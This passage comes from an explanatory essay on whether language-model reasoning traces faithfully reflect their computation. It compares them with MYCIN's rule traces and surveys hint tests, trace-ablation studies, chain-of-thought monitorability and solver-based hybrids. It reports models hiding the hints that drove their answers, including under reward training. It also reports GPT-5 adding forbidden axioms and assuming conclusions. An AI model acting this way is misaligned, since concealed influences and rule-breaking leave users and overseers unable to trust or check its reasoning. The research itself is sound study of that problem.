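*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that makes some of these unwritten steps easier to read. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Researchers can then compare the activations at any point with these patterns and list the tokens that match best.

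The researchers gave several Claude models sentences such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The test resembles the rerun at the end of Davis's TEIRESIAS session.

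The lens also shows calculations taking place one after another in a single pass. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". A model can therefore write one thing while computing another, with no sign of the computation in the text.

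Writing steps down reduces a model's need to carry them out internally. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest lens patterns at every token, excluding words the model was about to write. This harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. If so, traces can help produce the answer even on problems that are not especially hard.

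The lens makes only a small part of the computation readable. The patterns it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and it shows only concepts that fit in a single token. A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 how many characters the lines of a passage had, numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked it to continue the passage instead, the model still broke its lines at about the right length, but no numbers appeared in the lens and the same replacement made no difference.

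Models can sometimes report what is in their activations. In one experiment, researchers inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning" into the activations for the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. The model named the right word in most trials, but the researchers had begun its reply with a claim to have detected something, so it only had to supply the word. Reporting one strong concept is also much easier than describing a method of addition.

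### Rule traces and reasoning traces

The table compares MYCIN's rule trace with the raw reasoning trace of a transformer.

| | Rule trace | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixed the meaning of the terms? | The builders and medical experts, who named each parameter and wrote the rules that used it | Nobody in particular. The model learned its use of words from human text, and reinforcement learning can change it |
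| Is the record complete? | Yes for the rules tried and the questions asked, but not for the workings of the interpreter | No. The model can take any number of steps within a pass without writing them |
| Do later steps have to use it? | Later rules had to use the recorded conclusions, which were stored in the patient's data, but not the trace itself | Only if the problem needs more successive steps than one pass allows. Otherwise the answer can come directly from the question |
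| What does an edit change? | Editing the printout changes nothing. Editing a rule or an answer and rerunning the program changes every conclusion that depends on it | Editing the text changes the input for every later token, but may leave the answer the same |
| Which follow-up questions can it answer? | A limited range, including WHY, HOW and why a rule was not used, mostly from records | Almost any question in ordinary language, but the reply is new text that may not match the computation |
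| Does it include justification? | No. The reasons for the rules were not in the program | Often, but the stated reason may be false, or may have had no effect on the answer |
| Does it include strategy? | Only implicitly, in the order of goals and clauses. NEOMYCIN later made it explicit | Often, as a stated plan, but the model may not have followed it |

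## Experiments on whether reasoning traces are faithful

MYCIN printed its explanations from records its rule interpreter made as it worked. A language model keeps no such record in readable form, so researchers have to test whether its reasoning traces are faithful. They change the question or the trace and check whether the answer and the trace respond as they would if the trace were faithful.

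### Hints in the question

In a hint test, researchers add a cue that makes the model more likely to choose a particular answer. If the model then switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the cue.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Before asking GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a multiple-choice question, they showed the models several solved examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, the models often chose that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

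Turpin and colleagues compared similar questions with and without the cue but did not change the traces, as a forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out. Their comparison shows that something outside the stated reasoning affected the answer, but not that the stated reasoning had no effect.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, a data tag containing the answer, and a message claiming that the answer came from unauthorised access to a system. They scored only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint. The score is the share of those cases in which the trace mentions the hint.

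Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. Researchers then add a hint to each question, suggesting an option the model did not choose, and ask again. The model now picks the suggested option in 40 cases, one of the other two options in 8, and its original answer in 52. If the traces mention the hint in 12 of those 40 cases, the raw score is 12/40, or 30%.

But a model can also switch by chance, because a program draws its tokens at random. The 8 switches to options that nobody had suggested indicate how often this happens. They average 4 for each of the two options, so about 4 of the 40 switches to the suggested option were probably chance too, and in those cases there was no influence to report. The corrected score is

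12 / (40 − 8/2) = 12/36 ≈ 33%

This correction assumes that, without the hint, the model would be no more likely to switch to the suggested option than to any other. If the suggested option is the right answer, the model might often have found it on a second try. If 20 of the 40 switches would have happened anyway, the score would be 12/20, or 60%. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doubts that Anthropic's own correction for guessing works in every case.

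Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 25% and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) mentions two further results from the Anthropic study. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't take length as a sign of openness. When reinforcement learning taught models to rely on hints to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

Barez and colleagues cite another study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The score also depends heavily on the hint. Young describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model's traces are in general.

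### Changing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and changed the trace. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 traces, most of them three to six sentences long, and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer.
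- They had another model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it, then let the tested model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the trace, then let the tested model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population that has at least four. The original trace multiplies the two figures and gets the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from the false figure and got 6%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%. The question still gave 24%, so the model had followed its trace.

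On other questions the model hardly used the trace. The middle columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
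| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended most on the trace for algebra, where it did badly without one. This fits the argument that a model needs its trace only when a problem is too long for a single pass. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, which shows that a model can depend on a trace without benefiting much from it.

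Giving the model dots in place of a trace did not raise accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why traces helped. Rewording the trace made almost no difference to accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording. Both experiments tested one model from 2023. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which filler tokens helped models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after special training.

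Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. In another experiment, with sums, models relied less on the trace when they were larger or the sums were easier. A more capable model's answers can thus be harder to explain from its trace, because it can answer the same questions without one.

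If altering a trace changes the answer, the trace must have had some influence. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have carried out the same reasoning silently, in which case the trace would still describe that reasoning correctly. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning and so could not tell these cases apart.

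### When the trace does not mention the hint

A trace that does not mention a hint may still have helped to produce the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested this. They gave hints to three small models, and at least 80% of the resulting traces failed the hint test in every setting. They then ran other tests on the failed traces.

Replacing these traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for one combination of model and hint. With two larger models, the figure reached 72%. When the answer changed, the model had needed the trace to reach it, even though the trace left out the hint.

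They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the trace. To do this, they combined questions and traces from runs with and without the hint. The probabilities here are invented:

| Question | Trace | Probability of the suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 60% |

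Adding the hint to the question while keeping the old trace raises the probability by 20 points, which is the direct effect. Replacing the old trace with the one written when the hint was present raises it by 50 points, which is the indirect effect. In the last row, neither the question nor the trace mentions the hint, so the difference must come from something else in the trace.

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when a data tag contained the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the tag reveals the answer, so the model only has to rationalise it, whereas the squares influence the reasoning more subtly.

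Traces usually end by stating an answer, so Lanham and colleagues reworded only their beginnings. If the traces in the newer study also stated their answers, some of the indirect effect may come from a sentence such as "so the answer is B" rather than from the steps before it.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces that don't mention a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many traces for each question. For one model given the professor hint, at least one trace in a set of 16 mentioned the hint nearly 90% of the time. But this would also happen if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89), and someone who read a single trace would then find no mention of it 87% of the time.

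The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint in traces was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They therefore repeated two of their tests on traces that did not even contain the hint's words, and their findings stayed the same.

So a model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used its stated steps to reach the answer, but the reader can miss where those steps came from. Suppose a patient's relative suggests a wrong diagnosis, and the model writes a medical argument for it that leads to its answer. A physician who reads the argument cannot tell that it began with the relative's guess.

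### Three commercial models on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task close to MYCIN's, which was to reach a medical conclusion from a patient's findings and explain it. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. They could not inspect the models' internal states, so they changed the prompts in three ways.

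In the test they call causal ablation, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and ran the question again. This removed a step's evidence from the question, whereas Lanham and colleagues had altered the written reasoning.

Removing a quotation changed a model's answer only 10% to 12% of the time. It made a correct answer wrong 5% to 11% of the time and a wrong answer right 14% to 31% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful.

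However, the models had answered far more questions correctly than wrongly, so the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives the expected effect on 100 questions:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Expected right afterwards | Reported right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 89.9 | 90 |
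| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 78.5 | 78 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 83.4 | 84 |

Removing the evidence therefore did more harm than good for all three models. The paper's text gives Claude's loss of accuracy as 1 point, but its detailed results give 8, which fits the other figures. The correction rates are imprecise because each comes from only 8 to 14 questions.

The low share of changed answers is weaker evidence than it seems, since medical cases often contain several signs of the same disease. One diagnostic question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The researchers removed the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still included the baby's several hospital stays for bacterial infections. A model could have used the infections to reach its diagnosis and still given the same answer without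 the quoted words.

MYCIN would often have done the same. Three rules supported the *E. coli* diagnosis described earlier. Without one of them, RULE084, the certainty would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.69, and *E. coli* would still have been on the list. But the interpreter had used RULE084, so a HOW explanation that cited it would have been accurate. To show that a model did not use a finding, researchers would have to remove every other finding that could have led to the same answer.

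The positional bias test resembled Turpin's. The researchers showed each model three solved questions with the correct answer always at B, then a new question with the correct answer somewhere else. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and their accuracy rose slightly. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but the pattern had apparently not influenced the answers, so omitting it did not make the explanations unfaithful. Newer models may resist this cue better than models from 2023, or the medical questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

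In the third test, the researchers added a line to the question stating that a particular option was correct. When the option was wrong, the models usually chose it anyway:

| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong option suggested | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
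| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. Mentioning the hint therefore did not make the answer more reliable, but it let the reader object. MYCIN also let its users object when it listed the physician's own suggestion of *E. coli* beneath the rules.

Some features of the test may exaggerate the problem. The prompt presented the hint as the correct answer, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as an instruction. The explanations had to be two to four sentences long, which left little room to mention the hint. The researchers also detected mentions by searching for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed indirect ones. Still, a physician who read one of ChatGPT's or Gemini's short medical arguments would have seen no sign that it started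 from an unsupported line in the prompt.

The models wrote these explanations because the prompt asked for them, and may have reasoned at greater length before writing anything visible. The results therefore apply to the explanations users read, and perhaps less to the full reasoning traces.

### Explanation or evidence

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They consider an explanation faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and it leaves out no relevant cause. Hint tests have found traces that omit a relevant cause, and intervention tests have found answers that do not depend on the stated steps.

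Barez and colleagues also describe traces with errors that the model corrects without saying so. In one, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the written steps lead to a perimeter of 33, but the model gives 30. It must have got the 13 from somewhere other than the written calculation.

Their soundness requirement is stricter than "faithful" as used so far. A trace that accurately reported a bad argument would fail it, and so would MYCIN's accurate report of a wrong rule. But their main objection does not depend on this requirement. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They recommend that researchers keep using traces to communicate with people but check them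 against the model's internal computation before relying on them as explanations.

METR replies that a trace can be very informative without being faithful in every detail. It repeated Anthropic's hint test with difficult mathematics questions whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It used only questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue, a note about a software change, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

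METR then estimated how likely each model was to work out a clue's answer without writing anything. Anthropic's clues were simple enough for every model to do this, so no model needed to mention a clue to use it. For harder clues, a model had to write out at least some of the calculation.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed a trace to use the clue. Under its relaxed definition, a trace passed if it either showed every major step in working out the clue or mentioned that the model was using one. METR found only three traces that may have failed this test. A trace would pass if it showed the full calculation, even if it claimed that the numbers had come to the model in a dream. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

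HOW reported both the steps behind a conclusion and the source of its facts. As the dream example shows, a trace that passes METR's relaxed test may give the calculation correctly but misstate where the numbers came from.

METR also gave the traces to another language model and asked it to decide whether each answer came from a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did nearly as well on clues simple enough for a model to use without a reasoning trace. METR concludes that even an incomplete trace can reveal what a model is doing.

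A detector this accurate still raises many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flagged run in five would be a real case. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues, because they otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. It acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

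Korbak and colleagues similarly value traces because models that reason in human language, unlike other AI systems, give overseers something to read. They call this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They want developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its trace.

Much of this dispute comes from using traces for different purposes. METR's detector only had to determine whether the model had used a clue, and it could look for signs of that in thousands of traces. A physician reading the trace for one patient doesn't know which improper influence to look for. If the trace omits the influence that decided the answer, it is inadequate for the physician, even if most traces contain enough evidence for a detector.

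### Newer measurements

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, using the same six kinds of hint as the Anthropic study. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

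These scores are mostly higher than those Anthropic reported for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison is uncertain because the scores depend on how researchers detect acknowledgements. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

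A keyword search found signs that the hint was acknowledged in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But the answers may leave out the hint simply because they are shorter, and a trace can mention a hint without stating that it mattered. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will often miss a mention of the hint in the trace.

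Hint tests usually ignore cases in which the model keeps its original answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* examined cases in which models kept the correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67% to 76% of the total, and many models did not mention the cue in them either. The paper counts this as hidden unfaithfulness, although a trace can omit a cue that had no effect and still be faithful. An overseer might still want to know about the cue, since it could affect the next answer.

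These rates describe large groups of traces, but a user normally needs to know whether one particular trace is faithful. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Shen and colleagues developed FaithCoT-Bench to evaluate methods for judging individual traces. Such a benchmark faces the problem Lanham and colleagues described, because someone has to decide which traces are faithful without a readable record of the model's computation.

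Developers now measure monitorability directly. OpenAI has built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and has published some of them so that other researchers can repeat the measurements. Some of the 13 evaluations resemble hint tests, while others examine how a model carried out a task or whether the result has a certain property. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that monitors detected misbehaviour more effectively in practical settings when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions.

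Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. In its September 2026 safety card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's traces were substantially less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*).

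## Language models that hand the reasoning to a rule engine

A language model can write a reasoning trace and then give an answer that does not depend on it. Some researchers avoid this by having the model translate the question into a small program, from which a separate solver derives the answer by applying fixed rules of inference. Some solvers use backward chaining, as MYCIN's interpreter did.

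*Logic-LM* (2023) describes the design in three steps:

1. A language model translates the problem and the question into a formal language.
2. A solver derives the answer. The same program always gives the same result.
3. A language model or a set of fixed rules puts the result into English.

The solver's steps can then serve as the explanation. An ordinary model draws its answer a from p(a | q, t), where q is the question and t the trace. In the hybrid design, the model draws a program c from p(c | q), and then

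a = solver(c)

The question does not appear in this second expression, so it can affect the solver's result only through the program. A language model could still misreport that result in step 3.

### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built and tested an early version in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one example, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent arrives, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model breaks this into two smaller questions and writes a line of code for each, recording that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter. The solver then finds, in its list of family rules, that a daughter's son is a grandson, and concludes that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson.

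They used Codex as the translator and compared the method with ordinary written reasoning on ten sets of questions. The method did better on nine. In another experiment, the model wrote the same kind of program but had to predict the result itself. The last column gives the model's accuracy in that experiment, calculated from the reported changes.

| Questions | Written reasoning | Program and solver | Program without solver |
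|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% | 58.7% |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 48.5% | 58.9% | 39.5% |
| Plans for a kitchen robot (SayCan) | 86.4% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% | not tested |

Codex could often set up a mathematics problem but not calculate the answer. Current models calculate far better, so handing the calculation to a separate program probably improves accuracy less than it did, but the advantage for explanation does not depend on that improvement.

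The method did worse on StrategyQA, a benchmark with questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Many of these questions are hard because they require facts that a solver cannot supply. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model had to supply the densities of pears and water, and the solver only compared them. Codex also made many syntax errors in Datalog, the formal language used for these questions, probably because its training data contained little Datalog.

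A wrong program could also produce a right answer. Human judges examined programs that had led to right answers and found more than 90% fully correct for mathematics but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. The model correctly answered yes when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps listed Afghanistan and India as countries in Pakistan.

Lyu and colleagues had the model write English comments beside the code so that people without programming experience could follow it. The solver ignored these comments, and in the main experiments nothing ensured that they matched the code. MYCIN's English explanations were more likely to match its reasoning because the program generated them from the rules it ran.

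### RULE037 as a logic program

MYCIN's RULE037, from the dialogue about hospital infection, shows what can go wrong in translation. Suppose a language model reads the rule in English and writes it in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules:

```
category(X, enterobacteriaceae) :-
    gram(X, negative),
    shape(X, rod),
    oxygen(X, facultative),
    acquired_in_hospital(X, no).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the commas between the conditions mean "and". This version leaves out the certainty factor of 0.8 and the weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*, but is otherwise correct. Now suppose the model overlooks the word "not" in the English rule and ends the program with `acquired_in_hospital(X, yes)`. Both programs run without errors. For two organisms that are both gram-negative, facultative rods, they conclude:

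| Program | Infection acquired outside hospital | Infection acquired in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Enterobacteriaceae | no conclusion |
| Mistranslated | no conclusion | Enterobacteriaceae |

If a physician asks the mistranslated program about the hospital patient, the solver's chain derives that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae from four facts: it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient acquired the infection in hospital. All four facts are true, and because the solver used them all, the chain is as faithful as the one from the correct program.

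The mistake is also plausible, because MYCIN's RULE050, which came up in the TEIRESIAS session, draws a conclusion about the same family of bacteria only if the patient did acquire the infection in hospital. A physician would therefore have to compare the program with the original rule to be sure of finding the mistake. TEIRESIAS made this comparison easier by translating its code back into English.

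A translation can also look right and behave differently from the original. Prolog's "not" operator, `\+`, succeeds whenever the program cannot prove the statement that follows it. If the model had ended the rule with `\+ acquired_in_hospital(X)` and nobody had entered where the patient acquired the infection, the program would have concluded that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae, whereas MYCIN would have asked the physician.

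Once someone has found the wrong word, they can change `yes` to `no` and run the program again, which reverses both conclusions in the second row of the table. Editing a language model's reasoning trace has no such predictable effect. A reader can also replay a solver's chain and check each step separately, without running experiments to find out whether the steps affected the conclusion.

But the chain cannot show why the program contains `yes`. If the physician asks why a hospital infection counts in favour of this family, the chain ends at the rule. MYCIN's traces ended there too, but someone could ask the expert behind each rule. Here a language model wrote the rule, and Lyu and colleagues concede that this stage of their method is "still opaque". The model may have written a reasoning trace while translating, but that trace may be unfaithful in the ways already described. A misleading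 hint could also lead the model to write a program that produces the suggested answer, and the hint would not appear in the solver's chain.

### Errors that a solver cannot catch

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such errors in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion. The models had to write the premises in Lean as axioms, which are statements a proof may assume, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean is a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

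When the models translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found no systematic distortion of the premises, though they had suspected that the models might distort them to make a proof succeed. Both models usually reported that they could not find a proof rather than forcing one, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The results were worse when the researchers separated the two tasks and told the models not to change the axioms while proving. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it had assumed the conclusion. A program can detect the added axioms by comparing the axioms before and after the proof.

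DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed its axioms, but some were wrong from the start. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further statement that the last summer Olympics were held in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, making it identical to the conclusion. The proof was valid, and another language model that checked the translation missed the error. In its reasoning trace, however, DeepSeek-R1 had written that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The trace is therefore still useful when a solver supplies the proof, since it may be the only evidence of how the model chose its axioms.

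A translation can also fail by leaving out facts that every reader knows. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example with two premises, that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. People conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but a solver may be unable to decide whether he did, because the program does not state that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. MYCIN's knowledge base had a similar gap about *E. coli*, but its experts had written the rules to work without the missing fact.

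One way to reduce such errors is to translate a problem several times and take the most frequent answer, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. This helps with random slips but not with a misreading that recurs in every translation. *HyperLogic* (2026), which presents a set of Chinese logic problems, combines translations by two models with several audits and expert review, and still warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

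### Writing a whole knowledge base

Each program described so far answers one question. A language model could also write a lasting knowledge base, which would avoid much of the labour that made expert systems expensive. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built a system that does part of this. A user enters a topic, such as Plato. The system asks a language model for related concepts and the relations between them, stores the replies as Prolog facts, and repeats the request for each new concept. By their estimate, the system produces about 900 facts in two minutes for 35 cents at one typical setting.

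They checked ten random lines for each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. Of the 250 lines from Claude Sonnet 3.7, 99.2% were correct, as were 99.6% of those from GPT-4.1. They also compared 76 facts with the public database Wikidata. Only 36 matched automatically, but most of the apparent contradictions came from looking up the wrong item, such as a film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. After correcting for this, they counted 60 of 62 facts as right.

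These results show that models can state well-known facts accurately in Prolog, but not that they can write an expert system like MYCIN, whose rules combined several conditions. Garrido-Merchán and Puente confirmed that the files for another 25 topics loaded and answered a simple query, but did not test chains of inference or explanations based on them. They also measured how many of the stored facts were right, which doesn't show how many important facts were missing.

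The system stores a one-sentence explanation from the language model beside each relation, as a comment that Prolog ignores. Like the canned text in commercial expert systems, the comment can go out of date when an expert corrects the fact.

In *Critique of impure reason*, a review in *eLife*, Sim and Chen (2025) propose a design closer to MYCIN's task. A medical language model would extract diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines, and a solver would apply them to a patient and print its chain of inference. They call the framework conceptual and theoretical and report no results.

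Their article gives three such rules as an example. Under the first, a patient with raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea has a serious problem inside the skull. Under the second, a scan that shows no bleeding or swelling rules out a haemorrhage. The third then suggests an ischaemic stroke, one caused by a blocked blood vessel. A physician could object to the third rule because some patients have raised pressure and a normal scan without having had a stroke. That objection would be much harder to make if the model gave only the diagnosis.

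If the rules came from published guidelines, a physician could also compare each rule with its source, which would help with errors like the one in RULE037. But a guideline may omit the reason for a rule, as MYCIN's experts did, and the solver's chain would then omit it too. Sim and Chen also want to show physicians the language model's reasoning trace alongside the solver's chain. Physicians would need to know which is which, because only the chain is certain to show how the solver reached its diagnosis.

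Rules also cover only some of the questions physicians ask. Sim and Chen note that methods based on graphs and decision trees are easier to interpret but may do less well on ambiguous or complex cases, which are common in practice. A physician can ask a language model whether a frail patient is likely to benefit from an operation and get a reasoned reply. Before a solver could handle that question, someone would have to define "frail" and "benefit", and the answer may depend mostly on those definitions.

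### Proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026, language models produced mathematical proofs that computers could check but people could hardly follow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in it.

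The check shows that the conclusion follows from the axioms but does not explain why the result is true. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in Claude's parts and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

The proof also doesn't record how Claude found it. A model may try thousands of flawed arguments and keep only the one that passes. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the solver's chain is the process that produced the answer, whereas a Lean proof is closer to a justification, which can be correct however it was found.

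Lean's guarantee has the same limit as a solver's. The checker confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement correctly states the intended problem. When the second of these articles appeared, nobody outside the project had reported making that check for the Riemann Hypothesis.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with a Lean version and a 166-page paper. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from the paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.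 Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the paper does not explain the proof that was checked in Lean.

Mathematicians already accept the axioms behind a theorem, so they can accept the theorem without knowing how a model found it. Medical rules lack this advantage because each rule is an assumption about the world. If someone entered the mistranslated RULE037 in Lean as an axiom, the checker would accept a proof that the hospital patient's organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.
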